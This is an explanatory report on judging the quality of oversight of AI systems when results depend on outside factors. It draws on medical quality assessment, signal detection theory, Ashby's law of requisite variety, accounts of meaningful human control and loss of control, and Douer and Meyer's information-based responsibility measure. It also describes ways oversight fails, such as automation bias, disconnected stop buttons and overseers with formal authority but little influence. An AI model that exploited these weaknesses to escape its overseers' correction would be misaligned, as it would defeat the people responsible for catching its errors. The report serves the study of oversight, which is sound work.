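# Judging the quality of oversight when results depend on outside factors

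## Why results alone do not show whether oversight is good

Oversight means watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong with it. The overseer is the person, organisation or program that does this, such as a senior radiologist who rechecks brain scans after an AI tool has read them, a bank examiner, or a program that screens another program's answers before a customer sees them. An oversight arrangement consists of the people involved, their tools, the rules they follow and their powers to correct or stop the system.

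Governments increasingly require oversight of AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These requirements are of little use unless someone can tell good oversight from poor oversight, and the obvious test is whether harm went down. Much of the literature defines good oversight in roughly this way. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main objective of oversight and bases its account of effectiveness on that. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes effective oversight as oversight that "reliably reduces the risks" of using an AI system. The working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ties effectiveness directly to a lower likelihood and severity of harm.

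This describes the purpose of oversight well, but it is incomplete as a way to measure quality. "Reduced" compares the harm that happened with the harm that would have happened without the overseer, and only the first can be observed. Observers therefore have only an outcome record, the count of harms or successes over some period. That count depends partly on the overseer and partly on outside factors, meaning influences on the result that the overseer does not control. Gaube and colleagues describe a case in which a hospital's AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans and a senior radiologist audits its findings. The number of patients harmed by a missed bleed will depend on the radiologist, but also on how many patients arrive with a bleed, how good the tool is, and whether an emergency doctor happens to doubt the report before acting on it.

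### Three factors behind the rate of harm

A simple model separates the overseer's part from the rest:

*rate of harm = hazard rate × chance that the overseer misses a hazard × chance that a missed hazard does damage*

A hazard is a fault or dangerous event that could do damage if nobody stops it. The outcome record reflects the product of three factors: how often hazards arise, the chance that the overseer misses one, and the chance that a missed hazard does damage. The first depends mostly on the system and its surroundings, and the third depends on luck and other people. Only the second depends on the overseer, and it is the one an evaluator wants to know.

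This invented example, with figures calculated for this report, illustrates how much information about the quality of oversight is lost when we look only at results. Suppose hazards arise independently at an average rate of one a decade, and every missed hazard does damage. Overseer A misses 10% of hazards and overseer B misses 50%, so B is five times as likely to miss a given hazard. The chance of a period without harm is e^(−h), where h is the expected number of harms in that period. The last two rows of the table change only the outside factors.

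| Arrangement | Hazards per year | Share missed | Missed hazards that do damage | Harms per year | Chance of ten years without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.1 | 10% | all | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Overseer B | 0.1 | 50% | all | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| A, with five times the hazards | 0.5 | 10% | all | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| B, with a third party catching most misses | 0.1 | 50% | one in five | 0.01 | 0.90 |

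With equal hazards, a decade without harm is only about 1.5 times as likely under A as under B. After such a decade, someone who began with no idea which of the two was in charge should be about 60% confident that it was A. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take around 75 years without harm, and neither the overseer nor the system would stay the same for that long. Part of the problem is that hazards are so rare that there is a 37% chance of none arising in the decade, in which case the record gives no evidence about either overseer's work.

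More data would eventually solve that problem, but not the one in the third row. When A faces five times as many hazards as B, their harms occur at exactly the same rate, so their records are statistically identical however long anyone collects them. In the fourth row, a weak overseer with a good backstop likewise produces the same record as a strong overseer without one. An evaluator who could count hazards as well as harms could compare A and B much better, since A would face five hazards a decade and B one. But hazards that the overseer missed and that did no damage tend to go uncounted, so the total is often unavailable just where it is needed.

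A statistical rule of thumb leads to a similar conclusion. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating deployed AI systems, calculates how many trials without a failure are needed to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below a given level. It takes 29 trials for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, provided the trials are independent and resemble real operating conditions. In the invented example, each hazard is one trial of the overseer, so at one hazard a decade, 29 trials would take 290 years.

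The three-factor model resembles one in Srivastava and Sah's *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which writes the expected loss from an automated decision as the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity of the harm. Controls and oversight affect the second term, but that term combines the overseer's misses with whatever happens after a miss, so the model above splits them. Their equation holds only if harm never occurs without a failure and the degree of automation does not change how often the system fails. They acknowledge that the second condition may not hold. A firm may test a system more thoroughly because it will run with little supervision, or a highly automated system may encounter more unusual cases because it handles many more cases overall. The hazard rate then depends on the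 oversight arrangement, which makes it even harder to compare two arrangements by their harms. Srivastava also drops the first condition, because a system can do harm while working exactly as intended, or because someone misuses it.

Srivastava and Sah also unintentionally illustrate how little one can learn from a result about the factors behind it. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to the probability of failure, times 0.9 for harm given failure, times an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million. Solving for the probability of failure gives 0.98 per deployment. But an expected loss is an average over many deployments, and $440 million was the loss from one. The answer also depends on the numbers they assumed for the other two factors. With an exposure of $1 billion, it would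 be 0.49. They present the case as an illustration, but their estimate of the savings from better oversight rests on the same figure.

"Missing" a hazard can also mean noticing a fault but failing to stop it, so Srivastava breaks the overseer's contribution into detecting the failure, acting on it in time, and containing it. If the probability of each step is conditional on success at the step before, the product of the three is the share of failures that the overseer stops. An overseer who detects 90% of failures, acts in time on 80% of those and contains 90% of those acted on stops about 65% (own arithmetic), so more than a third get through. Part of the shortfall may come from how the job is designed rather than from the person doing it. For example, a reviewer may see the fault but have no authority to halt the system.

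Srivastava needs further assumptions to get from this product to a reduction in harm. The important one is that failures the overseer misses are as likely to do damage as failures in general. If overseers mostly catch the harmless ones, the formula overstates how much harm they prevent. The chance of a miss also depends on how hard the hazards are to spot. If a reviewer catches 95% of obvious faults and 50% of subtle ones, they catch about 90% overall when there are nine obvious faults for every subtle one, but about 55% when that ratio is reversed, with no change in skill. So even the overseer's own factor can be compared only between overseers who face similar cases.

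### Structure, process and outcome

This problem arose in medicine long before it arose in AI, because patients can die despite good care or recover despite poor care. The standard way of sorting the evidence comes from a 1966 article by the physician Avedis Donabedian. Fifty years later, Berwick and Fox (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, counted 5,784 citations of it. The reprint, Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, distinguishes three things an assessor can examine. Outcome is what happened to the patients, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival. Process is what the doctors did, judged against what the profession knows to be good care. Structure is the setting in which they worked, such as the facilities, the equipment, and the staff's qualifications and organisation.

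The division applies fairly easily to oversight. The outcome is the record of harms. The process is what the overseer does, which might be measured by the share of cases reviewed or the time taken to respond to an alarm. The structure is who has the job and what training, tools, time and authority they have.

Donabedian calls outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care and sees real advantages in them, since few people dispute that survival is good and deaths are easy to count. But he also describes limits on what one can infer from them. "Many factors other than medical care may influence outcome," he writes, so an assessor has to hold those other factors constant before drawing conclusions. Some outcomes take decades to appear, too late for the appraisal to be useful. Even when poor outcomes do indicate poor care in the aggregate, they do not show where the deficiency lies. This last limit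 would matter most to someone trying to repair an oversight arrangement, because a rise in harms looks the same whether reviewers are inattentive, overloaded or ignored.

Process evidence shows more directly whether the doctor practised properly. In one hospital that Donabedian cites, the pathologist reported a certain abnormality of the womb in 60 to 65% of tissue samples, when the true figure was between 5 and 8%. A physician acting on those reports would have treated many patients wrongly. Donabedian allows that an assessor interested in the physician's reasoning could still judge it sound, since the faulty data came from someone else. Similarly, an overseer of an AI system who works from bad logs could reason soundly and still make wrong decisions.

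Judging process requires someone to decide first what good practice is, and Donabedian acknowledges that the resulting estimates are less stable and less final than those drawn from outcomes. Process evidence also tends to come from records that the practitioners wrote themselves, so it is hard to know whether one is rating the care or the paperwork. One investigator he discusses reviewed the reasons for each poor rating and separated those that bad record-keeping could explain from those it could not. Hospitals with more problems of one kind tended to have more of the other. This is mildly reassuring about the use of records, but it does not show that they can replace direct observation of the work.

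Structure, such as facilities and staff, is the easiest thing to document but the furthest from what people care about. Judging care this way assumes that good structure leads to good care, but Donabedian objects that the link between structure and process or outcome is often not well established. Langer, Lazar and Baum raise the same worry about AI regulation in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, which contrasts simple checklists that may not work with expensive empirical tests.

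### Detection, false alarms and readiness to flag

For an overseer who has to sort sound cases from faulty ones, the most useful process measures come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise. Its two basic measures are the detection rate, which is the share of real problems that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that the overseer flags. The first uses only problem cases and the second only sound ones, so neither changes merely because problems become more common. This removes one of the outside factors that distort the outcome record.

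Both numbers are necessary, since anyone can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything. An overseer who stops every case will have no recorded harms, unless someone counts the harm done by stopping good work.

The theory combines the two in a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Suppose each case gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Sound cases produce impressions scattered in a bell curve around a low average, faulty cases produce a second bell curve around a higher one, and the overseer flags whatever falls above a certain line. In the basic version of the model both curves have the same spread, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for people who work with automated classifiers. The position of the line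 is a separate quantity, the criterion, which reflects the overseer's general readiness to flag. A teaching handout from the University of Birmingham gives the formula for sensitivity:

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve that has a given share of the area below it. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about 1.28 for 90%. For 20% and 10%, it is about −0.84 and −1.28.

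Two reviewers can be equally good at telling problems from sound cases and differ only in how readily they flag. For example, if one reviewer catches 80% of problems with 10% false alarms, their d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12 (own arithmetic). If the other catches 90% with 20% false alarms, their d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, which is the same. Their outcomes would not show that they are equally skilled, because the second reviewer lets through half as many problems and so, other things equal, will have half the harms. But if 10 in every 1,000 cases are faulty, the first reviewer raises 99 false alarms and the second 198. Whether catching one more problem is worth 99 more interruptions is a policy question that depends on how much harm a missed problem does compared with a false alarm, not on d′.

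Plain accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, does not help much either. With equal numbers of sound and faulty cases, both reviewers score 85%. When only 1% of cases are faulty, the first scores about 90% and the second about 80%, though neither reviewer has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on AI decision aids, where measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people demand before they act.

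A recent experiment with AI overseers shows the pattern in real data, along with some of the method's limits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as quality reviewers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The evidence exposing the error was always on screen. The researchers varied how much the assistant said about its own checking, from nothing to a long description of verification steps, and whether each customer review named the restaurant it described.

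When the reviews carried no names, longer accounts made the overseers more suspicious. Between the barest and the most elaborate version, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while the detection rate stayed at 99% or above. Because d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers were still as able to tell errors from correct work and had only lowered their threshold for flagging an error. They calculate that the extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

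The conclusion is probably right on average, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. When an overseer catches nearly every error, z rises steeply, so tiny changes in the detection rate can offset large changes in the false alarm rate. In the published figures, the pooled d′ holds steady because missed errors fell from about four in 285 to none. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the most suspicious of the five models, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, and the formula gives a d′ that falls from about 2.2 to below 1. However, in 98% of all correct rejections, the overseer named the requirement the restaurant had broken, so the overseers were evidently not rejecting at random. Harder errors that the overseers sometimes missed would have tested the conclusion better.

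All of these measures require knowing which cases were faulty, and in ordinary operation nobody does. Evaluators therefore judge the arrangement against theoretical criteria, measure the overseer's information and influence, plant errors, and use test cases with known answers. Audits, investigations of single incidents, and outcome records statistically corrected for outside factors also provide some evidence. People weighing any of this evidence are prone to outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision better or worse depending on how it turned out.

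## Conditions an overseer must meet whatever the result

An overseer whose stop button is disconnected cannot do the job, and an evaluator can discover this on the first day, without a record of outcomes. The finding would still hold if ten harmless years followed. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn such judgements into general criteria that an evaluator can apply before any result is known.

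### Four conditions for a human overseer

Sterz and colleagues work out what a person would need in order to reduce risk, and they arrive at four conditions.

The overseer needs causal power, defined as the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. The amount needed depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. Watching is not enough, and neither are "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or actions that nobody else in the workplace follows up.

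Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation in which they have to decide. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. The overseer's knowledge does not have to be complete.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep, drugs, a seizure or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Acting fast does not rule out self-control. They count a person who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, as having made a real decision, though they acknowledge others might call it a mere jolt.

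Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist overseeing an admissions tool could have the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires and use them to override the tool whenever it ranked people of colour highly. Intentions can also go wrong less dramatically when a hiring manager has to both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness, because fairness may mean interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

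Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues describe badly designed oversight that gives people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. By Sterz and colleagues' account, these people are not morally responsible for the harm, even if preventing it is their job.

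### Do the four conditions guarantee good oversight?

Harm can still occur when all four conditions hold. An overseer who knows enough for the job can misjudge a hard case. An overseer might also reasonably decide that shutting down a hospital system would endanger more patients than a suspected fault, and the fault then turns out to be real. Neither case refutes the claim, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not promise that an effective overseer prevents every harm.

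The word "sufficient" causes more trouble. Sterz and colleagues write that overseers have enough epistemic access as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. Since the main objective is to reduce risk, overseers who meet the conditions succeed almost by definition. But then nobody can check the conditions in advance, because whether the overseer knew enough depends on whether the risk went down. An evaluator can instead set the required level of knowledge beforehand, for instance by requiring the overseer to pass a test on the system's known failures. That can be checked, but whether people who pass the test go on to reduce risk is an empirical question.

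If levels are fixed in advance, the case for the conditions being necessary seems much stronger than the case for their being sufficient. It is hard to see how someone could reliably prevent harm with no means of acting, or no idea that anything was wrong. Sterz and colleagues' argument also mostly supports necessity. They reason that a person can usually mitigate risks reliably *only if* the four conditions hold. Their conclusion, that a responsible person with fitting intentions is "generally suitable" for the task, is more cautious than their definition would suggest.

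Sterz and colleagues also leave "fitting" open. They define it as fitting for the overseer's role "or some other relevant standard", without settling who defines the role. A manager who thinks the overseer is there to keep the queue moving and an applicant who fears a wrong refusal could grade the same person quite differently. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, because different settings call for different levels of power and knowledge, and their paper doesn't address how much is enough. That is reasonable for a general definition, but it leaves evaluators to set every threshold themselves and gives them no way to rank a well-informed overseer with little power against a powerful one who knows less.

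Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder the four conditions. Training is the only factor they link to all four. Time pressure can undermine knowledge, and it can also undermine causal power, since an overseer who has only a split second to override may be unable to do so. Accountability may make overseers more attentive because they have to explain themselves, but if every override means filing a report, they may stop overriding.

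Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, is the most difficult factor for an evaluator. It is especially likely when the system works well, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and a long period without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Such a record may therefore help to weaken the conditions for good oversight, and an overseer who met all four conditions when appointed may not meet them three years later.

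### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask more broadly what it means for anyone to be in control. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. An "entity", such as a person, company or government, sets the goal and uses a "system", which can include people and institutions as well as machines, to reach it.

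The definition excludes two kinds of success that look the same as good oversight in a record of outcomes. Someone whose goal is for the sun to rise will succeed every day, but they do not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Someone who wins the lottery was not in control either, because chance alone cannot make success reliable. Similarly, anyone in charge during a decade without hazards would reach the goal of zero harm, whether or not they were in control. The definition also counts an entity as in control if it set a plausible goal and had a system with a high chance of reaching it, even if it missed. As with "sufficient" above, Chin and colleagues let the context determine how high that chance must be.

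They then describe four aspects of being in control. The entity must be able to set goals, and to change or abandon them when circumstances change. Its system needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again to see what the intervention changed. An overseer who corrects an AI system's settings but never checks the effect lacks a working loop.

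The system also needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise. A heating system lacks it if it can cope with mild weather but not a blizzard, or if it is powerful but its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). For example, a heater's maximum power does not help if someone has configured the heater never to use it.

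The remaining aspect, goal alignment, concerns the people and subsystems the entity relies on. Where their goals affect the entity's goal, pursuing them must contribute to it, or at least not jeopardise it. A delivery company needs its drivers to aim for timely delivery, but they can dislike its plans for expansion. Alignment and variety can conflict. Strict rules keep drivers aligned with the company's aims, but also leave them fewer ways to respond when a road is closed.

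### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1956 he derived it from a game with two players. One player, representing the disturbances, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the cell where they meet.

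Suppose an AI tool overpays benefit claims by €0, €100, €200 or €300, and a clerk can either leave the award alone or cut it by €100. This invented table shows the remaining overpayment.

| Overpayment by the tool | Clerk leaves the award | Clerk cuts it by €100 |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | −€100 |
| €100 | €100 | €0 |
| €200 | €200 | €100 |
| €300 | €300 | €200 |

A clerk who always responds in the same way gets four different outcomes. A clerk who cuts the award only when the overpayment is €100 or €300 gets two, €0 and €200, and no strategy gives fewer. In general, as long as no outcome appears twice in the same column, the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

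*least variety of outcomes = variety of disturbances − variety of responses*

Four disturbances have a variety of 2 bits and two responses have a variety of 1 bit, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 1 bit, which means at least two possible outcomes. To get every award right, the clerk would need four responses, such as cuts of €0, €100, €200 and €300.

Variety is the number of different outcomes, regardless of how bad they are. A sensible clerk would also cut the €200 overpayment to €100, even though this produces three different outcomes instead of two.

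The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment could overturn it, but people can often change the table. If the clerk could send any doubtful claim to a specialist who always got it right, the table would gain a column with €0 in every row, and that one response would be enough. Ashby adds a term for repeated outcomes, so if each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by log *k*. A third party who catches errors after the clerk has finished can have the same effect.

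The regulator also has to know which disturbance has occurred. A clerk who can make all four cuts but cannot tell a €100 overpayment from a €300 one will not get every award right. Counting an overseer's possible responses can therefore show that a task is impossible for them, but not that they will succeed at it.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

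Tracking means that the whole decision-making system, people and machines together, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if, among other things, they would not have believed it had it been false. So tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, as well as on what it does. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it did so by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, and an evaluator could have found this flaw only by changing the background.

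The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Then nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well.

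Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system should track, which may be those of operators, designers or legislators. Someone can also have control of a system and use it for bad aims. For example, a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is in control of it and culpable.

They also count changing the surroundings as a way to achieve control. A self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists may be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. This complicates the division between the overseer's work and outside factors, because how often hazards arise is an outside factor for someone watching the car but not for the planners who built the lane.

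### Applying the three accounts to a benefits clerk

A clerk at a benefits agency might receive an AI tool's recommendation on each claim, along with the applicant's file, and have to approve or change it before it takes effect. In the best case, the clerk can correct any decision, reads the files, stays alert and wants applicants to get what the law entitles them to. The clerk also understands where the tool tends to fail and accepts being held accountable for the decisions, and the agency uses the corrections to improve the tool. This would be good oversight under all three accounts. If the agency ignored the clerk's corrections and nobody else checked the tool, the oversight would be flawed under all three. The table shows some cases where the accounts lead to different judgments.

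| Variation | Sterz and colleagues | Chin and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves everything unread, but the tool responds reliably to the right facts, and its designer watches over it and accepts responsibility | The clerk is ineffective | The agency can be in control | The system can be under meaningful human control |
| The agency wants to save money by refusing valid claims, and a capable clerk shares that aim | The clerk is ineffective | The agency can be in control of its goal | The system can be under control, for a bad end |
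| The clerk reliably corrects errors from the files, but nobody is in a position to understand what the tool can do | The clerk can be effective, if the files are enough | The agency can be in control | Tracing fails |

The accounts disagree mostly because they assess different things. Sterz and colleagues assess a person, Chin and colleagues assess an entity together with everything it uses to reach its goals, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess a whole chain of people and machines. In the first variation, the clerk contributes nothing, and an evaluator asked whether the clerk's oversight works should say so, even if the agency pays every claim correctly. The agency is relying on the designer and should know that before the designer leaves.

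If the agency wants to refuse valid claims, being in control does not excuse it, so the evaluator needs a separate standard for judging the goal itself. Tracking can supply that standard only if the evaluator treats the reasons of the legislators who created the benefit as the relevant ones, rather than those of the agency's managers. Chin and colleagues mention cases in the Netherlands where AI wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud, and class them as misalignment between an AI system and the organisation using it. That classification assumes that the organisation did not want those results, because if it had, it would have been in control but still in the wrong.

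If the agency replaced the clerk with a monitor, a program that checks the tool's decisions, Sterz and colleagues' definition of human oversight would no longer apply, because it requires supervision by at least one natural person. Chin and colleagues' questions about the control loop, variety and alignment would be easy to apply to the monitor. Tracing would require a suitable person elsewhere in the chain.

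### Capacity and performance

One objection is that these criteria mostly establish what an overseer can do, not what the overseer does. The clerk could pass every check in March and still approve wrong refusals in June. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, an overseer who reduces no harm is not effective, however well equipped. Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge that critics see little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone.

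I think the objection is right about what passing such a check means, but it weakens a finding of failure much less. If the clerk cannot change a decision, the clerk will not correct any wrong refusals, and collecting more data would not alter that. A failed condition also shows what to repair, which a poor outcome does not, as Donabedian pointed out about medical care.

Chin and colleagues' notion of effective variety partly answers the objection, because it covers what a system will do. A clerk who may overturn any decision, but whose manager complains each time, has plenty of intrinsic variety but little effective variety. To establish this, an evaluator has to watch the clerk at work or check how often the clerk has overturned decisions. Much the same is true of the other conditions. An evaluator can inspect a stop button, but pressing it gives better evidence that it works. The most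 convincing evidence that a clerk knows enough to spot a wrong refusal is that the clerk has spotted some. Intentions are the hardest to check, because people with bad intentions have good reason to hide them and can behave well while they know someone is watching.

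## Measuring an overseer's influence and information

A log of decisions is enough to compare what the benefits agency's AI tool recommended with what the clerk decided, and no record of harms is needed. Information measures quantify this comparison. Some show how far the clerk's decisions depart from the tool's recommendations, while others show how much information the clerk has that the tool lacks.

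### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a result before seeing it. A result with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so unlikely results carry more, and entropy is the average over all possible results:

*H = sum of p × log₂(1/p)*

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the clerk's tool recommends approving 90% of claims, its recommendations have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because someone who always guessed "approve" would be right 90% of the time.

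Conditional entropy, H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose the clerk overrides 5% of the tool's approvals and 5% of its refusals. Someone who knows the recommendation still has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the final decision, because the clerk may not have followed it. Without the recommendation, they would know only that 86% of final decisions are approvals, and their uncertainty would be 0.58 bits.

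The difference, about 0.30 bits, is the mutual information between the recommendation and the final decision. It measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when the two are independent.

### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use these quantities to measure a person's share in what a person and a machine do together. Z is the action finally taken, and the automation variables are what the machine measured, how it analysed the measurements and which action it chose. The measure is

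*Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)*

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the final action, and the numerator is the part that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. For the clerk, Resp is 0.29 / 0.58, or about 0.49.

Resp is 0 when the numerator is 0, which happens only if the automation variables completely determine the final action. A clerk who always follows the tool scores 0, and so does one who always does the opposite, because in both cases the decision can be predicted from the recommendation. Knowing the automation variables cannot increase the average uncertainty about Z, so the numerator cannot exceed the denominator and Resp cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the final action is statistically independent of the automation variables. If every claim ends in the same decision, H(Z) is 0 and Resp is undefined.

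"Responsibility" here means a person's actual causal contribution to the result and does not by itself imply blame. It counts only the person's *unique* contribution, so a clerk who studies every file and independently reaches the tool's conclusion each time scores 0, even if the clerk would have caught any error. The model also attributes to the person all the variation that the machine does not explain, so a clerk who tosses a coin to decide when to override the tool is credited with the resulting random variation.

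Resp depends on the cases as well as the person. If the tool approved half of all claims instead of 90%, the same 5% override rate would give a Resp of 0.29 instead of 0.49 (own arithmetic). If the tool approved 90% but erred only once in 1,000 claims, a clerk who corrected every error and nothing else would score about 0.02, because there would be so little to correct.

### A weapon operator with the last word

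Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon that detects objects, classifies each as a target or a harmless object that resembles one, and attacks the targets. In one version the weapon attacks only if the operator authorises it, and in the other it attacks unless the operator aborts. Either way the operator can overrule the machine, so the final action is always the operator's choice, X. Resp therefore becomes H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the machine's classification.

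To calculate this, Douer and Meyer model the operator and the machine as two imperfect detectors, each with its own sensitivity, d′. A rational operator needs less evidence to engage an object the machine has classified as a target, and more to engage one it has classified as harmless. The size of this shift depends on the machine's reliability. They use the model to find the probability of each combination of machine classification and human choice, then calculate the entropies from those probabilities.

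In the main example, one object in five is a target. Resp falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the operator, Resp is close to 1. When the two are equally sensitive, Resp is 40–60% if both are good detectors. It is 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

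The result changes if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, Resp is below 10% when the operator and designers agree but rises to 40–50% when their decision thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. The operator then has reason to distrust the machine's recommendations, even though it is more sensitive, because they reflect someone else's priorities.

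Douer and Meyer conclude that requirements to keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading, since someone with formal authority over every attack may have almost no effect on which attacks take place. The operator may also be legally blamed for results they contributed very little to. The two versions of the weapon get the same scores because their model doesn't account for time. In practice, an operator with three seconds to abort an attack is in a much weaker position than one whose authorisation the machine must wait for.

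The calculation also assumes that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is. It further assumes that the operator and the machine draw on separate evidence, such as an optical image and a radar signal, so that their errors are unrelated once the object's true nature is given. Someone who oversees an AI system by reading the system's own summaries would violate this assumption and would usually have less to add. The general measure also requires that the probability distributions are known and stationary, meaning they do not change over time. A tired or newly trained operator violates stationarity, so Douer and Meyer suggest calculating Resp repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes.

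Their result supports the claim that authority does not guarantee influence, but does not show that operators with little influence are doing a bad job. In the model, an operator with poor eyesight and an excellent machine should defer to it most of the time. Resp also weights situations by how often they occur, not by what is at stake. An operator who agrees with the machine 9,999 times and then stops it from attacking a hospital has very little average influence, though that one intervention may be the whole reason for having an operator.

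### The same influence with different results

The invented example of the benefits clerk shows that influence has little to do with quality. The tool approves 90% of claims and is wrong in 5% of its approvals and 5% of its refusals. The table compares four clerks (own arithmetic). The first three override 5% of the tool's approvals and 5% of its refusals, and the last overrides 95% of each. The final column shows how much information the clerk's decision adds about the correct answer.

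| Clerk | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Resp | Information added about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the errors | 95% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.29 bits |
| Half of the overrides hit errors | 95% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.07 bits |
| Overrides at random | 95% | 90.5% | 0.49 | 0 bits |
| Overrides every correct decision and leaves the errors | 95% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.29 bits |

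Resp is the same for all four because its formula has no term for the truth. Random overrides reduce accuracy because 95% of them change decisions that were already right. An evaluator who had only the log of recommendations and final decisions could not tell the first clerk from the third, however many claims the log contained.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Real people show a similar gap between influence and quality. Douer and Meyer report two laboratory experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first, 60 students acted as factory inspectors and decided whether a rectangle was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the same item.

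The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and bad items overlapped. Half the students had a d′ of 1 and half had a d′ of 2.3. Each student did 50 practice trials and 50 further trials with each of two systems, one weak and one accurate. The table shows the influence a perfectly rational student would have had, the influence the students actually had, and how well student and system together told good items from bad.

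| Student's own d′ | System's d′ | Theoretical Resp | Measured Resp | Best possible joint d′ | Achieved joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

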